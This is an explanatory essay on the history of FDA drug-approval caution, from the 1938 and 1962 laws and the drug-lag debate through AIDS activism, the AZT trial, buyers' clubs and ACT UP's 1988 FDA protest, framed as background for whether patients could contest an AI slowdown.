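# AIDS activism against FDA caution, and whether patients could fight an AI slowdown the same way

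## Why the FDA was cautious: drug approval before AIDS

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS and their allies, most visibly the protest group ACT UP, argued that the agency's caution was killing patients. Within about four years, the agency had loosened its rules on experimental drugs. Patients with other diseases copied the campaign. It is relevant again because leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed slowing the growth of the most capable models. People who expect AI to speed up medicine could argue that such a slowdown would kill patients, as the activists argued about the FDA's caution.

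The rules that the activists attacked were about 25 years old, and Congress had written them after a drug disaster.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The FDA gained its first power over new drugs after an earlier disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was a poison related to antifreeze, and it killed over 100 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, as the agency's historian Suzanne White Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* (2008). The act required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But a company could go ahead if the agency raised no objection within sixty days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

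Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took in the late 1950s. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago* (2012), an FDA anniversary article, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. Kelsey was one of seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed every new drug application in the country. At the end of her sixty-day review period, she asked the manufacturer, Merrell, for better evidence. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history from Washington's public broadcaster, she asked because Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe, though she did not think it unsafe at that point.

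The drug left the market in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe malformations of the limbs. The true number of affected children is unknown, but *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, a medical study of survivors, cites estimates of more than 10,000 worldwide. Routine tests on rodents had found the drug harmless, so Kelsey had no laboratory results showing the danger. Her refusal to accept thin evidence kept thalidomide off American pharmacy shelves, but Merrell had sent samples to 1,200 American doctors, some of whom treated pregnant women. Many of the doctors' patients did not know the pills were experimental. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) counts 17 American births of deformed infants tied to the drug.

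Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and extravagant advertising, but his bill had stalled until thalidomide revived it. Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously on October 2, 1962, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Researchers had to get informed consent from the people they tested drugs on.

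Critics have long argued that the new law did not fit the disaster that prompted it. Hooper and Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, observe that thalidomide worked as its makers claimed but was unsafe, and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law. This criticism is right about the demand for proof of effectiveness but less fair to the rest of the new law. The American victims were harmed through loosely supervised experimental use, which the consent rule and the new controls on testing did address.

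The new law required "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what its label claimed. It defined this as evidence from "adequate and well controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug had that effect, according to a passage quoted in a 1972 appeals court ruling on Justia, a legal archive. Lawyers consider substantial evidence a low standard, and one former FDA chief counsel placed it somewhere between a scintilla and a preponderance. The stricter requirement was that investigations be "adequate and well controlled", which the industry accepted in a late compromise without foreseeing how the phrase would be interpreted. By 1970 the FDA had written rules that refused uncontrolled studies as proof of effectiveness and, for older drugs whose approval was in question, asked for positive results from at least two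 clinical studies.

### How a drug is tested

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must show the FDA, usually with animal studies, that the test is reasonably safe. Regulations from 1963 divided human testing into three phases, and the current federal rule, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, still uses them.

- Phase 1 gives the drug to people for the first time, generally 20 to 80 of them. Researchers look at how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
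- Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, in controlled studies of up to several hundred patients.
- Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand patients, to weigh benefits against risks and to find out what doctors need to be told.

Controls matter because sick people get better or worse for many reasons. The federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* lists three things that researchers can mistake for a drug's effect: spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. A control group goes without the drug over the same period, so a difference between the groups suggests that the drug caused it. Random assignment stops doctors from steering their healthier patients toward the new treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the drug and who is getting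 a placebo, an inert copy of it. Before these methods took hold, company representatives gave samples to local doctors and asked for their impressions. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel at the time, recalled a typical reply: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

The rules never required placebos. Researchers could compare a new drug with an existing one, and often did so when giving patients an inert pill seemed unethical. They could not do this for a fatal disease with no existing treatment.

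Drug trials can also take a long time, because researchers must wait for some of the patients to die to learn whether a drug prolongs life. A surrogate endpoint shortens the wait. It is a laboratory measure, such as blood pressure or a count of immune cells, that stands in for survival or illness. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, without waiting to count heart attacks. But a drug may improve the measure without helping the patient, so the agency usually asked companies to keep studying the drug after approval. It later created a formal route, called accelerated approval, for approving drugs on surrogate endpoints while studies continued.

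### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

A drug approval system can make two kinds of error. It can approve a drug that does more harm than good (*wrongful approval*) or hold back one that would have done more good than harm (*wrongful delay*). For a trial of a given size, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

Victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than victims of a delayed one. A child harmed by thalidomide has a name and parents who can testify, but when people die of their disease in the years before a drug arrives, no doctor can say which of them it would have saved. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, wrote that the victims of delay lie in "an invisible graveyard", while newspapers report the victims of a bad approval as the FDA's failure. A paper from the Mercatus Center,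 a research group of similar outlook, similarly argues that fear of blame has led the agency to demand certainty that products will cause no harm. Both sources are hostile to the FDA, but the legislative history supports them. Congress expanded the FDA's powers in 1938 and again in 1962, each time after a drug had left victims the public could see.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority rests less on its statutes or budget than on what its audiences believe about it. Doctors prescribe a drug because they trust the agency's review, and companies follow its informal advice because they will need its approval for other drugs. Thalidomide gave the FDA a reputation for protecting Americans when other governments had failed to protect their own citizens. Approving a drug puts that reputation at risk in a way that waiting does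 not. More data may arrive while the agency waits, but an approval is hard to reverse, and withdrawing a drug is a public admission of error.

In Tabarrok's account, the FDA always leans toward caution. Carpenter thinks this can change, because delay also damages the agency's reputation once journalists and members of Congress listen to the people who are waiting. If Carpenter is right, the caution of the 1960s and 1970s owed a good deal to the silence of the people it hurt, and a loud enough group of patients could change the agency's conduct without any change in the science.

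Officials may fear the wrong kind of blame and still end up near the right policy, so none of this shows whether the FDA was too cautious. Judging that requires estimating the harms and benefits of its caution, which critics tried to do in the 1970s.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States. A *drug lag* is the delay between a drug reaching patients in one country and reaching them in another, and Wardell blamed the American lag on the 1962 amendments. New drugs appeared in the United States at 1.13 times the British rate in 1960 and 1961, but at only 0.52 times the British rate from 1966 to 1971. The sleeping drug nitrazepam reached Americans in 1971, five years after it reached the British. According to Econlib's encyclopedia, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe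 sedatives in the meantime. The estimate depends on how many Americans would have switched to nitrazepam.

The comparison takes up half of *Regulation and Drug Development*, by Wardell and Louis Lasagna. Lasagna had been one of the best witnesses for tighter rules before he became a critic of the way they worked. He had told Kefauver's hearings that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find", and had called it shocking that the FDA did not regulate experimental drugs before patients received them.

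The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the 1962 amendments cost patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs built on a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the amendments were responsible, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the amendments, so he attributed the whole drop to them. He then weighed the benefits patients lost on good drugs against the money they no longer wasted on bad ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

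Peltzman also concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law, which its sponsors hoped would stop bad drugs and let good ones through. He went through the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, resolving every doubt against the drug, and found that 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the waste from such drugs remained about the same fraction of what patients gained from new drugs.

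Peltzman's analysis has several weaknesses. His equation rests on 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation attributes that decline to the market and predicts a reversal, but a reader who trusts it less will see a decline that began too early to blame on Congress. The 1962 law was also less of a break than the dates suggest, since FDA reviewers had been weighing effectiveness informally since the late 1940s, as the legal scholar Lewis Grossman notes in *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (2016). And Peltzman left drug safety out of the article, though safety concerns had moved Congress to act.

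Defenders of the law could point to the ineffective drugs it had removed from the market. The amendments required the FDA to review the effectiveness of every drug it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Thirty expert panels began the reviews in 1966, and the agency then withdrew more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief".

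That record bears directly on Peltzman's method, which relied heavily on buyers to find out for themselves which drugs were no good. Sometimes they cannot. In the 1930s the FDA prosecuted the maker of Banbar, a diabetes "cure" of milk sugar and horsetail that some patients took instead of insulin. The maker produced grateful letters from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the same people had died of diabetes. (The court let Banbar stay on sale, because the law then required proof that the maker had meant to deceive.)

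A count of late drugs also treats every one of them as a loss. Thalidomide was a late drug by that measure, and Americans were better off for the delay. That example shows that some delay is worth having, but it is little defense of a five-year wait for an effective drug. Even Congress's own auditors took the critics' complaint seriously. In the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), Wardell reported that the auditors had traced the lag mostly to poor working practices at the FDA and in the industry. Wardell thought the underlying problem was the regulation itself.

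The FDA made a small concession in the mid-1970s, when its staff became more willing to meet companies between Phase 2 and Phase 3, but the law did not change. The critics had numerous studies but, as the political scientist David Vogel wrote in *AIDS and the politics of drug lag* (1989), "virtually no political influence". Drug companies lobbied for reform, but the patients who had died because drugs were delayed or never approved could not.

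### Counting lives on both sides

A small calculation shows what the critics had in mind. Suppose that a drug works with probability p. If it works it saves B lives a year, and if it does not it costs H lives a year. Releasing it T years before the trials are finished then gains, on average,

T × (pB − (1 − p)H) lives.

Suppose a drug has a 30 percent chance of working, and would save 1,000 people a year if it worked and kill 200 a year if it didn't. Releasing it two years early would save, on average, a net 2 × (300 − 140) = 320 lives. With these numbers, early release saves more lives than it takes, on average, whenever the chance of success is better than one in six.

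Early release saves lives on average, but it usually does harm. Seven times in ten, the drug does not work and kills 400 people in two years. Three times in ten, releasing it early saves 2,000. An official who releases drugs early because of the average will usually have to answer to a congressional committee, while one who waits will almost never have to explain the deaths that early release would have prevented.

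The formula assumes p is known, but the people most eager to estimate it are often the company and the patients. It also leaves out harm that appears only after years of use, and patients who give up a treatment that works for one that does not.

The formula's largest omission is the evidence lost when a drug is released early. It assumes that the trials finish on schedule and settle the question whatever the agency does. But patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo. When AIDS organizations later asked for trials open to any patient, FDA officials replied that the more open-ended a trial's design, the less likely it was to "provide answers". The history of streptomycin, an early drug against tuberculosis, supports them. American researchers in the 1940s had plenty of it and treated their patients well, but their data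 were less conclusive than the British data. In Britain the drug was so scarce that Austin Bradford Hill could justify giving it to patients chosen at random, and his 1948 report proved that it worked.

Suppose, in the same example, that early release leads doctors to keep prescribing a useless drug after a proper trial would have shown that it didn't work. The expected loss is 0.7 × 200 = 140 lives for each extra year, which would cancel the gain of 320 in about 2.3 years. Poor data can also reduce the benefit of a drug that works, if doctors use the wrong dose or hesitate to prescribe it.

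Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give a more complete version of the sum in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* In a standard trial, researchers set the bar so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. Statisticians call this chance the Type I error rate. The analysis assumes that an ineffective drug also has side effects, so here it is the rate of wrongful approvals. The three researchers asked what rate would do the least total harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

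The working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. The quantity to minimize is

p₀c₁(Nα + n) + p₁c₂N(β + γn).

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n the number of patients in each arm of the trial. The trial passes a useless drug with probability α and fails a good one with probability β. Before the trial, the drug is assumed equally likely to be useless or good, so p₀ and p₁ are both one half. The harm from side effects is c₁ per patient, which the paper sets at 0.07 on a scale where 1 is death. The harm from the disease is c₂ per patient, based on national data on deaths and disability. The term γn accounts for the harm of delay, because each extra patient in the trial keeps a working drug from everyone a little longer. When c₂ is far above c₁, missing a good drug does more harm than passing a useless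 one, and the best α rises.

| Disease (US data, 2010) | Severity, c₂ | Best rate of wrongful approvals, α | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. So the usual 2.5 percent is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones. If each drug has an even chance of working before it is tested, an α of 27.9 percent means that about 22 percent of the approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would be useless, not 27.9 percent.

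The direction of this result seems solid to me only in that any sensible weights would produce it, and the exact figures could easily change.

Increasing the prior chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 percent raises the best rate from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. The model also counts the full burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a good drug, although many good drugs relieve only part of that burden, and this biases the result toward leniency. It ignores what happens after approval, including the loss of evidence.

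The FDA has not adopted such a scale. Its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with prior knowledge, still lists calibrating to the Type I error rate first among design approaches, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

The figure for HIV/AIDS is close to the conventional 2.5 percent because the data are from 2010, by which time effective drugs had lowered the disease's severity to 0.10. In the early 1980s doctors had no treatment for the virus, and the same method would have placed AIDS much nearer the top of the table.

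## A fatal disease and one drug: 1981 to early 1988

AIDS destroys the immune system, so most early patients died of infections that healthy people fight off. American doctors reported the first cases in 1981, mostly among gay men. In 1984 researchers announced that they had found the virus that causes AIDS, later named HIV. By 1985 people could learn from a blood test that they carried the virus, often years before they fell ill.

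| Year | New US diagnoses | US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 335 | 129 |
| 1982 | 1,201 | 466 |
| 1983 | 3,153 | 1,512 |
| 1984 | 6,360 | 3,518 |
| 1985 | 12,026 | 6,997 |
| 1986 | 19,372 | 12,154 |
| 1987 | 29,070 | 16,456 |
| 1988 | 36,064 | 21,189 |

Of the 628 Americans diagnosed with AIDS in the second half of 1982, at least 427 had died by the end of 1984. By 1988 HIV was the third leading cause of death among men aged 25 to 44, according to CDC's *Mortality Attributable to HIV Infection/AIDS*. Larry Kramer, a New York playwright who helped found ACT UP, said that patients survived an average of two years after diagnosis and that drug studies took an average of seven to ten years. "Most of us won't be here when the answers come," Kramer told the Los Angeles Times (1989).

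People with AIDS expected to die before a drug in early testing reached the market, and unlike the unidentified victims of the drug lag, they could say so in public.

### Drugs from across the border

HIV stores its genes as RNA and must copy them into DNA before it can take over a cell. An enzyme called reverse transcriptase does the copying. A drug that blocked the enzyme should stop the virus from spreading to new cells, though it would not repair existing damage. At the first International Conference on AIDS, in April 1985, researchers discussed six drugs that had inhibited the virus in a test tube.

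Patients sought drugs abroad without waiting for the trials. The sociologist Steven Epstein, in *Impure Science* (1996), describes couriers who bought one of the six, ribavirin, for two dollars a box in Mexican border towns and carried it past US customs. Wealthier patients flew to Paris for HPA-23, a French drug.

Martin Delaney, a business consultant in the San Francisco area, was one of the ribavirin smugglers. He had joined a trial of a hepatitis drug, which cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers ended the trial because the drug was too toxic, and it never reached the market. Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage and that patients should be the ones to make such choices. In October 1985 he announced Project Inform, an organization that would study the unapproved drugs people were already taking.

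The trade grew into "buyers' clubs", which sold unapproved drugs cheaply and shared information about them. Project Inform counted ten in the United States by October 1987. Their legal status was unclear, and the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, was reluctant to close them when patients had "nothing else available except AZT", the one approved drug. The clubs also protected customers from some of the fraudulent treatments being sold. The director of one New York club, who had trained as an opera singer, said in 1988 that doctors were phoning for advice ten times a day.

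The clubs could not easily find out whether the drugs they supplied worked. Suramin, an early favorite of government researchers, stopped the virus in the test tube, but in patients it appeared to cause adrenal failure and may have hastened some deaths. French doctors had to take some patients off HPA-23 because it harmed the blood and liver. A toxic drug could shorten the lives of people with AIDS, even though Kramer wrote that they had "nothing to lose".

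### The AZT trial

Jerome Horwitz, a researcher in Michigan, made AZT as a cancer drug in the 1960s with government money, but it did nothing for mice with leukemia. In February 1985 the National Cancer Institute found that it blocked reverse transcriptase. Burroughs Wellcome, which had submitted it for testing, then supplied it for a six-week safety study in 19 patients. The virus stopped replicating in 15 of them.

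John James, a former computer programmer in San Francisco, thought this was enough. In May 1986 he announced in his newsletter, *AIDS Treatment News*, that an effective, inexpensive and probably safe treatment already existed, and that patients might have to wait two years for it. He calculated that, with deaths doubling every year, a two-year delay would account for three quarters of all deaths in the epidemic. His arithmetic is right if deaths double yearly, because the latest year then accounts for about half of all deaths so far and the year before for a quarter. Deaths actually grew more slowly, and 1987 and 1988 together account for about 60 percent of the total to the end of 1988.

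The weaker part of the argument was the claim that AZT was known to work. The safety study had no control group, and its researchers warned that simply joining a trial might improve a patient's appetite and sense of well-being.

A double-blind controlled trial had already begun. Between February and June 1986, Burroughs Wellcome and researchers at 12 medical centers enrolled 282 patients, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. Of these, 160 had AIDS and had survived Pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest of the infections. The other 122 had AIDS-related complex, a less advanced stage of the illness. The researchers randomly assigned 145 patients to take AZT every four hours for 24 weeks and 137 to take a placebo.

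An independent board that checked the results at intervals stopped the trial in September 1986. By then, 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died, according to *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), the trial's published report. If AZT had made no difference, each death would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of at least 19 of the 20 occurring in the placebo group would have been less than one in 80,000. Opportunistic infections, which exploit a weak immune system, developed in 45 patients on placebo and 24 on AZT.

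The trial was stopped early, when only 27 patients had completed the full 24 weeks. Among those with AIDS, the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, rose at first but was back at its starting level after 12 weeks. AZT also had severe side effects. About a quarter of the patients taking it developed anemia, and 21 percent needed blood transfusions. The trial could not show how long the benefit lasted or whether healthier people should take the drug. A later trial, Concorde, had discouraging results on the second question.

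A doctor who was treating AIDS patients at the time later wrote in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that the placebo deaths were puzzling because experienced doctors rarely lost such patients within four months of an attack of pneumonia. If that is right, AZT's advantage may have been smaller among patients who were getting good care. But poor care alone would have raised deaths in both groups, and almost all the deaths were in the placebo group.

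### The quarrel over placebos

The proof that AZT prolonged life came from deaths in the placebo group. The trial also barred participants from taking other medicines, because those could have made the result harder to interpret. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, told a demonstration in the summer of 1986 that the trial was "an insult to morality". She wanted researchers to give everyone the drug and compare their outcomes with the records of similar patients who had not taken it, as cancer researchers sometimes did.

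Douglas Richman, one of the trial's investigators, replied that AZT would probably have failed such a test. The drug made no difference to infections for the first six weeks, and it took even longer to affect survival. Richman argued that without a placebo group, doctors would have seen mostly the side effects and abandoned the drug. His argument is hard to rebut for a drug that worked this slowly.

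Research ethics allows doctors to assign treatments at random only while they are uncertain which is better. Patients could share that uncertainty and still want the drug, since a placebo had no chance of saving them. Officials had written the rules on human experiments after scandals in which researchers harmed people who had not agreed to take part. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) explains that these rules treated being a research subject as a burden from which vulnerable people needed protection. Many people with AIDS, however, saw a trial as the only way to get treatment.

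Some patients in the trial undermined it. In Epstein's account, patients in Miami opened their capsules and learned that AZT tasted bitter and the placebo sweet. Burroughs Wellcome then made the placebo bitter too, so patients had chemists test their pills. Others pooled their pills so that everyone got some AZT. Blood tests caught few people in the placebo group taking AZT, but any who did narrowed the difference between the groups and so delayed the result.

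The dispute intensified when researchers began testing AZT in people with HIV but no symptoms. One such trial gave 428 people a placebo and was expected to run for several years. Its rules barred participants from taking medicine to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, which some of their own doctors refused to believe. Gay newspapers wrote of "death by placebo". The trial's defenders replied that these participants were not close to death, and that a toxic drug might make healthy people ill without helping them.

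### A fast approval and a high price

The FDA handled AZT quickly. Within weeks of the trial's end, Burroughs Wellcome was giving the drug free, with the agency's support, to AIDS patients who had survived the pneumonia. About 4,000 people received it before approval, according to *Policy Questions Continue to Surround Treatment IND*, from ACCC, an association of cancer centers. The company applied for approval in December 1986, and the FDA granted it in March 1987, after a 107-day review, according to The Clinical Times. The agency did not ask for a Phase 3 trial. AZT went from the laboratory finding to the pharmacy in 25 months, at a time when testing and review typically took six to eight years.

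Itzhak Brook, the chair of the FDA's expert panel, cast the only vote against approving AZT. He worried that nobody knew its long-term effects and that doctors would prescribe it to people with mild symptoms or none, as some soon did.

Most of AZT's 25 months went on laboratory work and trials. The FDA's own review took less than four, which complicates the later charge that the agency was killing people with AIDS. Young thought the shortage was of potential drugs: "where do you get the ideas and where do you get the compounds from?" The activists could answer that the FDA's demands for evidence determined how long the trials had to be, and that one drug was not enough because many patients could not tolerate AZT.

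Even after approval, not everyone could afford the drug. According to *How AIDS Activists Fought for Patients' Rights* (Takach, 2022), Burroughs Wellcome charged up to $10,000 a year, then cut the price to $8,000 when Congress began asking about price gouging. It was still the most expensive drug ever sold. Government-funded scientists had invented the compound and helped show that it was active against HIV, but the company refused to disclose its profit. On price, the activists wanted the government to put more pressure on a drug company.

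### The treatment IND

The FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people is called an investigational new drug exemption (IND). Doctors could already ask for an unapproved drug for a dying patient, case by case, under a practice known as "compassionate use", and the FDA had sometimes been generous with it. Grossman notes that in 1984 the agency released ganciclovir, a treatment for an eye infection that blinded people with AIDS, on laboratory evidence alone.

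In May 1987 the FDA turned the practice into a formal program, the treatment IND. This was a form of *expanded access*, which means giving patients an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. The drug had to be for a serious or immediately life-threatening disease with no satisfactory alternative treatment. Companies could charge for it, but only enough to cover their costs.

The new standard of evidence for immediately life-threatening diseases was low. Edgar and Rothman explain that the commissioner had to allow the drug unless the evidence gave no reasonable basis for thinking it "may be effective", or showed that it carried an unreasonable added risk. "Immediately life-threatening" included diseases likely to cause premature death without early treatment, so even people with HIV who still felt well could qualify.

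This was a large concession on paper, but it had little effect at first. In February 1988 the FDA allowed its first treatment IND for an AIDS-related drug, trimetrexate, for pneumonia patients whom the standard drugs had failed, according to Pink Sheet's *NIH AEROSOL PENTAMIDINE CLINICAL STUDY*. By July the agency had approved only one of the four AIDS-related requests it had received.

The rule gave patients no right to a drug. A company or research institute first had to offer it, and insurers often refused to pay for experimental treatment. The FDA also expected the main trials to be "well underway, if not almost finished", according to FDA's *Treatment IND*. Eleven AIDS-related products eventually went through the program, and the agency later approved all of them, according to FDA's *HIV/AIDS Treatment INDs Allowed to Proceed*. This suggests that the FDA mostly released drugs that were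 already close to approval. The activists, whose slogan was "drugs into bodies", wanted drugs much earlier, while their value was still in doubt. They saw the program as little more than a written version of the old compassionate use.

### Pentamidine and the community doctors

Pneumocystis pneumonia was the most common cause of death among people with HIV, and doctors had reason to think they could prevent it. In one small trial, 16 of 30 untreated patients developed the pneumonia, compared with none of the 30 who took a preventive drug. Pentamidine, already used to treat the pneumonia, was another candidate, and patients could inhale it as a mist.

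In February 1987 researchers working with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran the government's AIDS trials, rated inhaled pentamidine a high priority. The institute did not begin recruiting patients for trials of the drug until June 1988, after more than a year of rewriting the plans and negotiating with the manufacturer, LyphoMed.

In May 1987, a group of activists asked the institute's director, Anthony Fauci, to issue guidelines recommending the drug. Fauci refused because there were no data showing that it worked. One of the activists, Michael Callen, went home to New York and told colleagues, "We're going to have to test it ourselves."

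Callen sat on the board of the Community Research Initiative, which people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors had just founded to run their own trials. Patients helped decide which drugs it tested and whether a trial used placebos. In San Francisco, doctors with many AIDS patients had formed the County Community Consortium, whose members gave out trial drugs and collected data during ordinary appointments. NIAID declined to fund the consortium's pentamidine trial, so LyphoMed and the University of California paid for it.

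The San Francisco trial compared three dosing schedules without a placebo. Such a trial can still show that a drug works if patients on one dose do clearly better than patients on another. Among more than 400 patients, 300 milligrams once a month sharply reduced repeat attacks, according to Pink Sheet. *FDA Will Speed Use of Key AIDS Treatment* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that in early 1989 the FDA agreed to early access for between 50,000 and 100,000 people. The agency's staff also went through the New York group's records. Epstein writes that the FDA approved the drug later that year, the first it had ever approved on community research alone.

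The long delay over pentamidine, which lasted more than a year, arose at the research institute and in its talks with the manufacturer, though activists often told the story as one of deadly bureaucracy. Patients and their doctors produced the evidence without lowering the standard of proof very far, and the FDA then accepted it.

### Who joined ACT UP

Kramer and others founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power in New York in March 1987, the same month the FDA approved AZT. Kramer called the FDA "the single most incomprehensible bottleneck in American bureaucratic history" in the *New York Times*. Independent chapters soon formed in other cities. By the end of 1988, the New York chapter had a budget of $300,000 and drew more than 150 people to its weekly meetings.

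Epstein reports that the researcher Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 New York members and found that 80 percent were men and 78 percent were white. Thirty-five percent had done some postgraduate study, and more than half had been to demonstrations before. Most did not have HIV. Many joined after close friends died.

These members could build on existing networks. Gay men in the large cities already had newspapers, political groups and doctors who were sometimes gay themselves, whereas patients with heart disease who want to organize must first find one another. Kramer had earlier helped found Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York AIDS organization. Lesbians brought experience from the feminist health movement, which had taught women to question their doctors, and veterans of the peace movement had experience getting arrested at protests. The New York chapter also had lawyers, artists and people who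 worked in the media.

Medical knowledge spread through the same networks. James's newsletter reached a circulation of 3,500 within a year. A 24-year-old Wall Street bond trader learned of his illness in November 1985. He knew nothing about AIDS until he found a small library run by the People With AIDS Coalition. In *"Annus Horribilis" and The War on Science*, a speech to AIDS researchers, he recalls that the library's back issues of Project Inform's newsletter gave him his "first kernels of hope". He later joined ACT UP's committee on treatments.

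Members also had reasons beyond the FDA to distrust the government. President Reagan did not speak publicly about AIDS until September 1985, and his administration repeatedly asked Congress for less research money than it was willing to give. The conservative commentator William F. Buckley Jr. proposed tattooing people with AIDS. Desperation drove the movement, but Epstein argues that its members could challenge doctors largely because they had money, education and confidence. Poorer people with AIDS, including many who injected drugs, had less of all three.

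### Pressure from the deregulators

The Reagan administration also wanted faster approvals. In 1981 Reagan signed an order giving the White House budget office oversight of new regulations, including the FDA's, according to Stubblefield's *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation* (2026). The administration revived its Task Force on Regulatory Relief in December 1986, a few months before ACT UP was founded. The treatment IND began as a 1983 proposal that stalled until demand from people with AIDS revived it, according to The Scientist's *FDA Issues Final Rules on Fast Track Drugs*.

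Conservative research groups wanted to go much further. A Heritage Foundation paper proposed ending the FDA's power to block new drugs. The agency would still certify the ones it found safe and effective, but doctors could prescribe the rest to patients who gave informed consent. *AIDS Treatment News* recommended a Heritage report, and Project Inform worked with another conservative group on a regulatory proposal.

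The drug industry's earlier lobbying had failed because Ralph Nader's consumer group and liberal Democrats in Congress opposed any loosening of the rules, according to *The Public Interest*. Those Democrats could dismiss complaints from drug companies more easily than complaints from dying constituents. When Representative Henry Waxman, a liberal who oversaw health legislation, objected to the treatment IND, the *Wall Street Journal* said it looked forward to hearing him explain himself to AIDS patients in his West Hollywood district. Edgar and Rothman found it ironic that sick gay men, whom the president had largely ignored, "provided the shock troops" for his deregulation of drugs.

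David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP's New York chapter, recalled that members worried about helping the deregulators, but not enough to stop. The deregulators wanted the government to demand less of drug companies. ACT UP's members wanted early access too, but they also wanted the government to search for treatments, run better trials and make insurers pay for experimental drugs.

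## The FDA protest of October 1988 and the charge that delay kills

In July 1988, FDA commissioner Frank Young spoke at a lesbian and gay health conference in Boston. ACT UP members filled the first three rows, holding signs that read "FDA, YOU'RE KILLING ME". Some lay down as if dead, and others held up watches with the alarms ringing. Young had come to announce that patients could import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Epstein writes that the news stunned many researchers, and that one federal AIDS official suggested Young had gone "temporarily insane". The activists thought the concession was too small and kept planning a protest to shut down the agency's headquarters.

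### Planning the protest

ACT UP blamed many institutions for the deaths, including drug companies, Congress and the government's research institutes. It targeted the FDA because the agency had a say in almost every way patients could get a drug. The FDA approved medicines for sale, had to approve each trial of an experimental drug, and could raid buyers' clubs and block imports. ACT UP described these powers in its *FDA Action Handbook*, which is quoted at length in United in Anger, a study guide to a documentary about the group.

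The New York chapter gave the handbook to its members about a month before the protest. Epstein describes 35 closely argued pages, while WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* gives the length as more than 40. The handbook explained how drugs won approval, included "drug horror stories" and listed the groups that researchers left out of trials. Jim Eigo and Mark Harrington, who helped write it, conceded that many agencies had neglected the epidemic but wrote that only the FDA was "actively blocking the delivery of promising drugs".

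Neither Eigo nor Harrington had trained as a scientist. Eigo had written experimental plays and fiction, as he recalls in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Jim Eigo* (2004). Harrington had studied German culture at Harvard and was writing scripts for a film company when he joined ACT UP.

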